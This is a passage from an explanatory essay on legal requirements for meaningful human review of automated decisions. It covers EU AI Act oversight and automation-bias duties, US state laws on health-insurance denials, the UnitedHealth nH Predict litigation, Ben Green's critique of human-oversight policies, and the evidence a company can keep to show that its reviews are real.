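Some American states are adopting similar standards. Elliott reports that from January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 will let people request a meaningful review of a consequential decision that went against them. The reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the decision. California's new privacy rules require businesses to let consumers opt out of automated systems for significant decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Elliott calls this exception a loophole. Under it, a wrong decision stands unless the consumer appeals.

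### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

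The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. They don't include furniture refunds or ordinary insurance claims, so Article 14 doesn't apply to most customer support agents.

These rules were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). High-risk systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to VdA.

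Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Reminders to verify did little in Skitka's flight simulator, as did a general warning in Vicente and Matute's largest experiment. A supplier that responded to Article 14 with only a training slide and a line of small print might leave reviewers as likely as before to accept wrong recommendations. The duty to help people interpret and override the output could achieve more, because it affects what evidence appears on the screen and how much work it takes to disagree.

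### Health insurance denials

Several American states require a person, often a clinician, to make or approve decisions to refuse health cover. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, bars health plans from denying care based solely on an algorithm. Georgia and Utah passed their own versions in 2026, according to Elliott. Georgia's takes effect in 2027 and lets insurers use AI to speed up approvals before treatment, but requires a person to review and approve every refusal.

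Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, probably wouldn't satisfy California's act. The act requires a licensed professional to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances, which a doctor can't do without opening the file. But a signed denial looks the same whether or not the doctor read anything, so a regulator would need activity logs or testimony to prove a violation.

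*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth* concerns what an insurer promised its customers. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 over Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for care after hospital stays, against the advice of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions.

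The complaint alleges an error rate above 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be applied to denials that nobody appealed.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could compare the company's conduct with what those documents said. The ruling did not decide whether the program had made the denials.

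Any company that describes its reviews to customers faces a similar risk. If the furniture shop's terms say that "a specialist considers every refused refund", a customer may be able to hold the shop to that, even where no law requires a specialist.

### Whether these rules improve decisions

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they require checks that, on the available evidence, people can't perform reliably. The policies also make faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

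Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

The evidence is more mixed than this argument suggests, because human reviewers catch some kinds of error well and others badly. Defenders of human review could cite Michigan, where fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong about half as often as automated ones. But 44% of the reviewed accusations were still wrong, and Green could reply that an agency with that error rate shouldn't be able to call its process safe just because a person was involved.

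Several of the nine reasons Crootof, Kaminski and Price give for involving a person have nothing to do with accuracy. An Uber driver who can tell someone with authority what happened benefits even if the decision stands. This is a good reason to let people be heard, but it doesn't justify claiming that the review catches errors.

Courts can also reject a symbolic review, as the Amsterdam court did. The legal requirement for human involvement gave the drivers something to enforce. But they had to go through two courts to enforce it, and most people who lose an account or a refund will never sue.

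Green's objection is strongest against rules that require only a person's presence or signature. Rules that require reviewers to have time, information and authority are harder to satisfy with a formality, though they still regulate the conditions of the review more than its results. Green's remedy is hard to transfer to private companies, because customers don't get to approve a shop's refund agent before the shop deploys it. A shop could adopt part of the remedy by testing its reviewers on closed cases and delaying the launch if they miss too many errors.

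### What a company can show

Companies can easily document that a review took place, but showing that the reviewer could have reached a different decision, and sometimes did, takes more work.

| Legal standard | Easy to produce | More convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to disagree | A written policy | Overrides that took effect without a supervisor's permission |
| Competence | Training certificates | Results on closed cases with known answers, including misread policies |
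| All relevant information | A sample screen | The record the reviewer saw, and a log of the sources they opened |
| Active consideration | Average review time | Longer reviews and more requests for information in riskier cases |
| Awareness of automation bias | A training slide | The catch rate on seeded errors |
| A chance to be heard | A contact link | The customer's reply in the record, and a decision that addresses it |

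None of the standards described here sets a minimum catch rate. A company could have everything in the middle column while its reviewers catch only one in ten wrong recommendations. A measured catch rate of 70% would be much better evidence that the review is real, especially alongside a low rate of wrongful overrides, but a court would still have to decide whether the review was good enough.

Measuring the catch rate also carries a legal risk. If a company records a rate of 20%, an opponent could use that record against it in a legal dispute, and this risk may discourage some companies from testing. But Uber's experience suggests that a lack of evidence is risky too, and a company that finds a low rate can improve the review and record what it changed. Records of individual reviewers' performance are personal data, so the company also needs a lawful reason to collect them and a limit on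 how long it keeps them.

The shop should save each case record as it stood when the reviewer decided. If a customer challenges the refusal a year later, the payment log will show how the second payment ended, but that payment was still pending when the reviewer decided, so the refusal may have been reasonable.
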